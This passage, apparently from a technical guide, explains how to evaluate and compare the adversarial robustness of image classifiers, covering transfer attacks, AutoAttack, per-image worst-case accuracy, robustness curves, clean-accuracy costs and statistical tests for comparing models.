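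The studies probably disagree because their reference models differed in robustness. Awad and colleagues trained theirs with a budget of only 2 grey levels. Their adversarially trained DenseNet121 has 63.51% clean accuracy but 13.30% under 20-step PGD at 4 levels. Djilani and colleagues chose references from among the more robust models on RobustBench, such as a Swin-B with 56.16% robust accuracy, also at 4 levels. They describe earlier work on mildly robust references as complementary to their own, and did not test such models. Mild adversarial training may remove a reference's peculiarities but leave the weaknesses it shares with ordinary models, while stronger training may remove those weaknesses too. Neither study tested this by changing only the reference's training budget. The two studies also used different attacks, and one used a test budget four times as large as the other's.

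Djilani and colleagues provide some evidence for why robust references work better against robust targets. They measured the cosine similarity between different models' gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust references than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. A step along a robust reference's gradient therefore does more damage to a robust target. Awad and colleagues propose that adversarially trained models rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. Their maps of influential pixels highlight an ostrich's head, body and legs in an adversarially trained DenseNet121, but feather texture and background in the ordinary version. This explanation fits the transfer results, though a few maps can't establish it.

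The benchmark by Wang and colleagues can't resolve the disagreement, because it uses its adversarially trained model only as a target. In both studies that tried ordinary and adversarially trained references, the ordinary ones made defended targets look more robust on average, so an evaluator testing a defended model should include at least one adversarially trained reference.

### A defence that shares the reference's weaknesses

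The choice of reference can also change how defences rank against each other. One of the defended models that Djilani and colleagues tested combines the outputs of a robust and an ordinary model, which helps to preserve clean accuracy. It ranked second on RobustBench, with 58.50% robust accuracy. But seven attacks, including the momentum attack and GHOST, succeeded more often against it than against the plain adversarially trained models, whose robust accuracy was between 25.32% and 38.14%.

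Djilani and colleagues suspect that the model did poorly because of its ordinary component, which probably shares the weaknesses of the ordinary reference models used in the attacks. The model might have ranked quite differently if the attacks had used only robust references. Its poor result is useful information about attackers who rely on ordinary public models, but it doesn't overturn the white-box ranking.

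### When adversarial training appears to backfire

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) asked whether adversarial training still helps when the attacker's model differs from the target in several ways at once. Their three tasks were to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they trained 24 reference models without defenses, one for every combination of two separately collected photo sets (Bing and Google), three architectures, and four levels of class imbalance. They trained targets in the same 24 configurations, each in ten ways, one ordinary and nine with defenses.

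They measured the benefit of a defence as the relative fall in the attack's success rate,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{ordinary}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{defended}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}}.$$

The result was negative in 20.53% of assessments, meaning that the defended model was easier to fool than the ordinary one. Most of these failures (72.53%) involved attacks in the weakest of five classes, which had success rates of no more than about 20% against the ordinary model. When an attack's success rate is that low, a small change produces a large percentage. A rise from 4% to 6%, for example, counts as −50% on this measure, but is a difference of only two images in a hundred. Only 1.43% of the failures involved attacks in the strongest class, where the average loss was 2.72%.

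The defences were also weaker than standard adversarial training. Most used perturbed images prepared in advance, which made up 20% of the training set, and three used only noise or simple image changes. The strategy that generated new adversarial images during training reduced success rates by up to 96.69% on the bikes task. But when it failed, its average result was the worst of the nine, at −52.56%.

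Marchiori and colleagues report that failures were concentrated where the reference and target differed. Complete mismatches produced 28.70% of all failures and complete matches only 1.61%, but the two groups weren't the same size. A random reference and target differ in data source with probability 1/2, in architecture with probability 2/3 and in class balance with probability 3/4, so complete mismatches make up a quarter of the pairs and complete matches one in 24. If the assessments are spread evenly over the pairs, the defence failed in about 24% of complete mismatches and 8% of complete matches, which is a threefold difference, compared with an eighteenfold difference in the raw shares.

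The study calls a complete match between reference and target "white-box", but this is accurate only for ordinarily trained targets. None of the references had adversarial training, so defended targets were tested on images made with an ordinarily trained counterpart, as in the basic test. Given the evidence on matched references, adversarially trained references might have exposed more weaknesses.

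### Why the average can mislead

A defence can do well against most transferred attacks and very badly against one. An early example is the NIPS 2017 competition, which ran entrants' attacks and defences against each other. The winning defence scored 95.3% on average, but only 11.8% against the most effective attack on it. The highest worst-case score of any defence was 53.6%.

An average can hide a failure of this size. If a defence scores 99.7% against nineteen attacks and 11.8% against a twentieth, its average is still 95.3%. The average also depends on which attacks are in the set, so adding ten weak ones would raise it without making the defence any better.

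A security claim should give the target's accuracy for each combination of reference model and attack, along with the share of images that the target labels correctly under all of them. The average accuracy is what to expect against an attack drawn at random from that set, but an attacker who learns which attack works will use it.

### Stating what the attacker knows

A transfer result is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. Suya and colleagues recommend classifying attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what each query returns (only the label, a few scores or all of them), how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. They also record whether pretrained models are available.

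Leaving these out can make one attack look better than another only because it had more help. ODS-RGF had access to four reference models and needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four models. They first tried transferred images, and ran Square Attack only on those that failed. This combination needed 117 queries and succeeded every time, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time.

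Evaluators should report the exact weights of the reference model as well as its architecture. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used model library, has released newer ResNet weights that are more robust than the old ones, so two evaluators who both attack "ResNet-50" may be using different models.

The term "success rate" also needs a definition, because papers calculate it differently. Suppose a target labels 60 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 6 of those 60 without correcting any of its earlier mistakes. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer, which gives 46%. Marchiori and colleagues count only images that the target labelled correctly before the attack, which gives 10%. The formula in Djilani and colleagues counts every change of label, including a change from one wrong label to another, so it gives at least 6%.

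### How long to run the attack

Many studies compare attacks after the same number of steps, but the steps of one attack can take far longer than those of another. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on DenseNet201 for equal times. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better in equal time. When MIDI-FGSM ran for long enough, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 steps of a third attack, Admix-FGSM. Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing efficiency by running time.

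Running an attack for more steps may not make up for a badly matched reference model. When Djilani and colleagues ran attacks with ordinary reference models for five times as many steps, their success rate against an adversarially trained model rose by at most about three percentage points.

Deciding when to stop the attack is also hard. In Suya and colleagues' experiments, attacks fooled the reference model almost immediately, while success against the target was still low and rising. Stopping at the first success on the reference would have made the attack much weaker. Waiting for the reference's loss to level off didn't work reliably either. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked at around ten steps, but the loss on the reference kept rising until the end.

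An evaluator who owns the target could measure its accuracy after every attack step and report the lowest value. That would give the simulated attacker information that a real attacker without access to the target doesn't have. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the number of steps on a separate model and then measuring the target's accuracy once.

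## Comparing a base model and an adversarially trained model fairly

Testing on adversarial images transferred from one reference model measures a target model's robustness to that attack only. To claim that one model is more robust than another, the evaluator has to search for each model's own worst case, under the same conditions and with comparable effort.

### Fixing the conditions

The evaluator should choose the norm, perturbation budget, pixel scale and test images before running any attack, and use the same ones for every model. Otherwise, they could try several budgets and report only the one that favours a preferred model. For common datasets, following an existing standard is easiest. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) sets its leaderboard budgets at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet.

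The main comparison should test both models with the norm and perturbation budget used in the adversarial training, since the base model wasn't trained for any particular budget. Croce and colleagues list testing adversarially trained models under conditions that differ from their training among the flaws of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

The test images should be the whole test set or a random sample of it, including images that a model mislabels before any attack. Apart from adversarial training, the two models should differ as little as possible. RobustBench marks entries trained on extra data because such data raises both clean and robust accuracy. If only the adversarially trained model had extra data, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the data and the adversarial training.

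### A separate search on each model

The main attack is PGD on the target model's own loss, from several random starting points. An image counts as broken if any start leads to a valid image that the model mislabels, so further starts can only lower the measured accuracy. If one start has a 30% chance of fooling the model on a difficult image, ten independent starts all fail only 2.8% of the time. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starts worked well in earlier studies. Each new start needs to run only on the images that have survived the previous ones, which saves much of the computation.

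A fair comparison runs the same search on both models, but the best settings may differ between them. A step size that works well on one model's loss may work badly on the other's, so the evaluator can try the same short list of step sizes on both and keep every successful attack. Targeted attacks, which push the image towards one chosen wrong label, also help. Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than an untargeted attack, even though the untargeted attack is easier in theory because any wrong label will do.

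If the attack effort has to be unequal, more of it should go to the model claimed to be more robust. When that is the adversarially trained model, it should get the additional restarts and custom attacks. The base model seldom needs them, because PGD usually brings its accuracy close to 0%, which leaves other attacks little room to lower it further.

### Checking that the attack has converged

The standard check for convergence is to double the number of steps. If PGD leaves 52% accuracy after 50 steps and 49% after 100, it needs more steps. If accuracy is then 48.9% after 200, another doubling will probably change little. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of one grey level, though some cases have needed a million. They see little reason to limit the number of steps, since hardly any realistic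 attacker could run 100 but not 1,000.

An attack can pass the doubling test and still be weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on adversarially trained models, using seven fixed step sizes. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value their own attack reached. More steps would not have helped, so an evaluator who relied on doubling alone would have stopped with the weaker attack. Trying a different loss function is a better safeguard, and AutoAttack does this automatically.

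### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so the evaluator has nothing to tune. Two of them use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically to explore widely at first and search more finely later. APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the interval allowed for each pixel. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far.

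The first part of AutoAttack runs APGD on the cross-entropy loss, which works poorly when a model is extremely confident. For example, if a model gives the correct class a score of 10 and two other classes scores of 7 and 2, these scores convert to a probability of 95% for the correct class, and the gradient is easy to compute. If the developer multiplies every score by 10, each image still gets the same label as before, but the gradient shrinks by a factor of about fifty billion. With even larger scores, it rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

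The second part therefore uses APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, this is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 2) = −0.375. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss stays at −0.375. It becomes positive only when the model mislabels the image. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

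The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. It also targets nine wrong classes in turn. The fourth, Square Attack, is the search described earlier, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the other three to fail.

Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published models. The results below show how much accuracy can differ between the parts. The rows are labelled with each model's developers, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

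| Model | Budget | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
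| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

For the first model, one good attack would have been enough. The cross-entropy attack barely works on the model from Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein traced this to gradients that were zero for nearly every pixel value, and dividing the scores by a constant before the attack made the measured accuracy much lower. On the model from Xiao and colleagues, FAB breaks no images, while Square Attack breaks most of them.

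The MNIST results are relevant to the TensorFlow example. Square Attack was the strongest component attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models in the study. Testing digit classifiers only with gradient-based attacks may therefore overstate their robustness by a few points.

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 models, and came within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models. But Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and it is unsuitable for some models. RobustBench excludes classifiers that have mostly zero input gradients, make random choices when labelling an image, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that these features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Evaluating such a model requires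 an attack designed for its particular defence.

A custom attack can be worthwhile even for an ordinary adversarially trained model, but AutoAttack seems to suit standard adversarial training well. RobustBench accepts results from outside evaluators and lists the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in the RobustBench paper's 2021 snapshot, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 percentage points.

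The last addition is a set of transferred images, made with reference models chosen as in the previous section. If this transfer attack succeeds on many test images where the other attacks failed, the target's gradients are probably masked.

### Counting image by image

Once the attacks have run, the evaluator combines their results for each image. Suppose a model labels ten test images correctly. Attack 1 makes it mislabel images 1 to 4, and attack 2 makes it mislabel images 3 to 7.

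| | Images broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Attack 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
| Both attacks, image by image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 30% |

The stronger attack alone gives 50%, but only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both, so the best estimate of robust accuracy is 30%.

For attacks $A_1, \dots, A_K$, with $A_k(x_i)$ the image that attack $k$ returns for $x_i$, the worst-case accuracy is

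$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{k}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(A_k(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

The minimum has to be inside the sum, because outside it the formula would give the accuracy under the single strongest attack. The candidates should also include the original image, so that an image the model misclassifies doesn't count as correct when perturbing it corrects the prediction.

In code, the evaluator only needs one true-or-false value per image:

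```
for each target model m:
    survives[m] = (m labels the original image correctly), for every image
    for each attack:
        run the attack on the images where survives[m] is true
        set survives[m] to false wherever m mislabels a valid result
    robust_accuracy[m] = share of images where survives[m] is true
```

AutoAttack passes only the images the model still classifies correctly to its next attack, so a fragile model is quick to test. Scionis and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes AutoAttack used per image and found fewer than 200 for models that failed immediately and more than 7,000 for the most robust.

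The gain from combining attacks depends on how much their successes overlap. In the results above, it was 0.01 points for Carmon and colleagues' model and 1.94 for Xiao and colleagues' model. Carlini and colleagues concede that the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the combined figure, but they still prefer the combined figure because it resolves a common confusion, in which model A looks better under one attack and model B under another.

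### When a stronger attack changes the order

Replacing a weak attack with a stronger one lowers every model's score, but not equally, so it can change which model comes first. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 17 ImageNet models from RobustBench on the same 1,000 images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Two of the models swap places in the ranking when the attack changes from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack.

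| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (Chen and colleagues) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |

The WideResNet leads by 2.4 points under PGD and trails by 0.7 under AutoAttack. A difference of 0.7 points is seven images, well within sampling error, so the AutoAttack results give no good reason to prefer either model. They do show that the WideResNet's lead under PGD was unreliable. If AutoAttack also broke every image that PGD broke, it broke 60 more images for the WideResNet and 29 more for the XCiT model. That difference is more than three standard errors, so PGD was probably a weaker test of the WideResNet than of the XCiT model.

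Of the 136 pairs these 17 models form, only one other pair changes order, and a third pair ends in a tie. All 17 models had adversarial training, and they scored 1.1 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Among models like these, a PGD lead of ten points would probably hold under AutoAttack, but a lead of three might not.

The changes can be far larger when a defence interferes with one kind of attack. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results, the model from Zhang and Xu scores 9.7 points higher than the one from Carmon and colleagues under cross-entropy APGD, but 23.1 points lower under the full AutoAttack. Both figures come from all 10,000 test images, so chance can't explain the reversal.

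Dong and colleagues found in an earlier benchmark that the ranking of defences can also change with the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps. Croce and colleagues criticise that benchmark for leaving out some of the best defences and attacks, and for a few results that made models look more robust than their developers had claimed. Some of the changes in ranking may therefore come from weak attacks. Changes with the budget can be genuine, though, because one model may resist small perturbations better than another but large ones worse.

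A lower bound on one model's true robust accuracy proves that it is more robust than another model if it exceeds the other's upper bound. Two upper bounds alone can't prove this. One MNIST model in the AutoAttack study has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and AutoAttack gives it an upper bound of 93.96%. The other eight MNIST models all scored below 93% under AutoAttack. If the proof covers the same test images, the first model is more robust on them than the other eight, and no future attack can change this.

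### Accuracy at every budget

A single budget gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$. The evaluator should extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

Drawing the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget takes the least computation with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, because one run provides the whole curve. For example, if these perturbations measure 0, 3, 5, 9 and 12 grey levels for five images, with 0 for an original that the model already mislabels, accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0, 60% at 4, 40% at 8 and 0% at 12.

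Each PGD run uses a fixed budget, so the simple way to measure the curve is to do one full run per point. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for each image instead. With budgets from 1 to 16 grey levels, the search takes four or five runs per image, instead of 16, to find the smallest budget at which PGD succeeds. A success at a small budget also counts at larger ones, so the measured curve can't rise as the budget grows.

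The choice of $\varepsilon$ affects the ranking of two models only if their accuracy curves cross. Scionis and colleagues show such a crossing between two CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_2$ norm. At the usual budget of 0.5, a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations scores 71.1% under AutoAttack, and a model trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations together scores 58.9%. At some larger budget, the second model overtakes the first.

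Scionis and colleagues also propose a single score for the whole curve. They divide the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve of an ideal model, which for each image takes as large a perturbation to fool as the best model in their collection. The two CIFAR-10 models score almost the same, at 59.5% and 60.4%, despite the 12-point gap at the usual budget. This avoids having to choose one $\varepsilon$, but it gives weight to every budget up to the point where the ideal model fails completely. Some of those budgets may matter little in practice, and a few may be large enough to change what the image shows. The score also depends on which models are in the collection. For comparing two models, the curves themselves are more informative.

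These curves come from combinations of smallest-perturbation attacks. Scionis and colleagues built each combination on 17 models by repeatedly adding the attack time that brought the largest improvement per query, then tested it on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image at the standard budgets, the $\ell_2$ combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and gave accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet model, it reduced the estimate from 20.3% to 15.5%. In $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack therefore seems sufficient for most $\ell_\infty$ comparisons, while an $\ell_2$ comparison on ImageNet could gain from a further attack. All the attacks in the combination rely on gradients, so it can't replace Square Attack as a check for masking.

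The same study describes a way to save computation when comparing a new model with an established one. The evaluator first attacks the new model with only 4,000 queries per image. More queries could only lower its curve, so if that curve is already below the established model's curve at 12,000 queries, the new model can't match the established one under that test. This is a sensible way to discard weak candidates, but it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because a better attack might lower that model's curve too.

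### What adversarial training costs on clean images

A comparison of robustness should always include clean accuracy, since adversarial training usually lowers it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this drop for 186 models in RobustBench. Papers on robust models rarely report how an ordinary model of the same design performs, so Bunzel collected those figures from other sources.

The next table lists RobustBench's leading model for each test, as VanillaBench recorded it in July 2026, and the average difference in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and ordinary models. The averages include only models for which Bunzel counted the ordinary model's accuracy as a direct match for the architecture.

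| Test | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's accuracy under AutoAttack | Average clean-accuracy difference | Models in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | −7.92 points | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −4.04 points | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −13.96 points | 10 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.52 points | 30 |

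All four leading models use MeanSparse, which modifies a model's internal features after training. Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so these standings may not include the best current methods.

The loss in clean accuracy is much larger when the robust model is compared with the best ordinary model of any design, at 12.01 points for CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$ and 29.47 for CIFAR-100. These figures measure what a user gives up by choosing a robust model over the best available classifier. They overstate the effect of adversarial training itself, because the best classifiers also have better architectures and sometimes more training data.

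The matched figures also have weaknesses, because they come from published papers and model libraries with different training procedures. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the torchvision figures from the library's older weights, although newer training methods give better ones. If the robust models benefited from newer methods, the true drop in clean accuracy is larger than the table suggests. For 94 of the 184 matched models, no figure existed for the architecture, so Bunzel used one for a related architecture. A developer who trains both models with the same architecture, data and schedule avoids these problems.

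Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a base model has 96% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, while an adversarially trained model has 88% and 53%. If an attacker perturbs a share $q$ of the images, the two models make equally many mistakes when $8(1-q) = 53q$, or $q = 13\%$. Below that share, the base model is right more often. This assumes that every mistake is equally harmful. If a successful attack does a hundred times more damage than an ordinary error, the adversarially trained model is the better choice even when attacks are rare. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

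### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of an accuracy. If its denominator is only the images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, as is common, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}),$$

so a low success rate can accompany a low accuracy. If a model labels 60% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 20% of those, its accuracy under attack is 48%. A model with 95% clean accuracy and a success rate of 40% scores 57%.

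The two measures can rank real models differently. In the ImageNet comparison, the XCiT model has higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the WideResNet, at 43.1% to 42.4%. But XCiT also classified more images correctly before the attack. The attack succeeded on 42.1% of the images XCiT had labelled correctly, compared with 39.1% for the WideResNet, so the WideResNet is more robust by success rate.

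Accuracy under attack is usually the better basis for choosing a model, because it counts every image on which the model can fail. The attack success rate is useful for the narrower question of how easily an attacker can overturn a correct answer. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which this rate ignores, so the rate tends to make the adversarially trained model look better than it should. Restricting the test to images that both models label correctly has a similar effect, because it removes the difference in clean accuracy from the comparison.

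### How much of a difference could be chance

The test images are a sample, and another sample would give slightly different results. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images, a 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is ±0.4 points for the 95.10% result in the TensorFlow example, which used 10,000 images. It is ±17 points for the first batch, where the base model labelled 16 of 32 images correctly. An accuracy of 50% has a margin of ±3.1 points on 1,000 images and ±1.0 on 10,000.

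This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. It describes accuracy under the attack that the evaluator ran, so "95.10% ± 0.4" doesn't mean that robust accuracy is likely to be above 94.7%. A stronger attack can only lower the accuracy, possibly to far below the interval.

When two models face the same original images, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. A paired test uses only the images on which they differ. Suppose model A survives on 520 of 1,000 images and model B on 500. Treating the results as independent gives a difference of 2.0 ± 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. Now suppose the records show that A alone survives on 40 images and B alone on 20. With $b$ and $c$ for these two counts, the difference and its margin are

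$$\frac{b - c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

or 2.0 ± 1.5 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 images would be as likely to favour B as A, like the toss of a coin. A split of 40 to 20 or worse would then happen only about 1% of the time. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

For the two ImageNet models, the published table gives only totals, not per-image results. But the seven-image lead under AutoAttack would pass an exact version of this test only if the models differed on nine images or fewer, and two networks of such different design almost certainly differ on many more. The 24-image lead under PGD might pass, depending on how many images they differ on.

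A paired test on images compares two particular trained networks. It can't show that one training method is better than another, because each method might have produced a better or worse network with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Reznik and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, which had only one trained copy of each model.

To compare methods, the developer has to train several copies with each and treat each copy as one observation. The number of copies needed depends on how much they vary. If two methods both varied as much as FGSM training with random starts in Pan's figures (a standard deviation of 5.3 points), and the developer trained five copies with each, their averages would have to differ by nearly eight points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. PGD training may well vary less, but the developer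 would have to repeat it to find out. Reporting only the best copy of each method favors the more variable method and the one with more attempts.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues recommend a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks over a long one of near-duplicates. They also advise comparing a new model with the lowest accuracy that anyone has since found for an older one, even if its developers reported a higher figure. A report on a base model and an adversarially trained model should include:

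- the norm, the budget, the pixel scale, and how the evaluator chose the test images
- each model's architecture, exact weights and training data, with the number of training seeds
- clean accuracy for both models on the same test images
- the steps, step sizes, restarts and loss functions of each attack, with the result of doubling the steps
- the reference models behind any transferred images
- accuracy under each attack, and the accuracy that remains when an image has to survive all of them
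- a curve of accuracy against budget for each model
- the number of images on which only one model survives, with a confidence interval for the difference
- the denominator of any attack success rate
- the code and the model files, so that others can try stronger attacks
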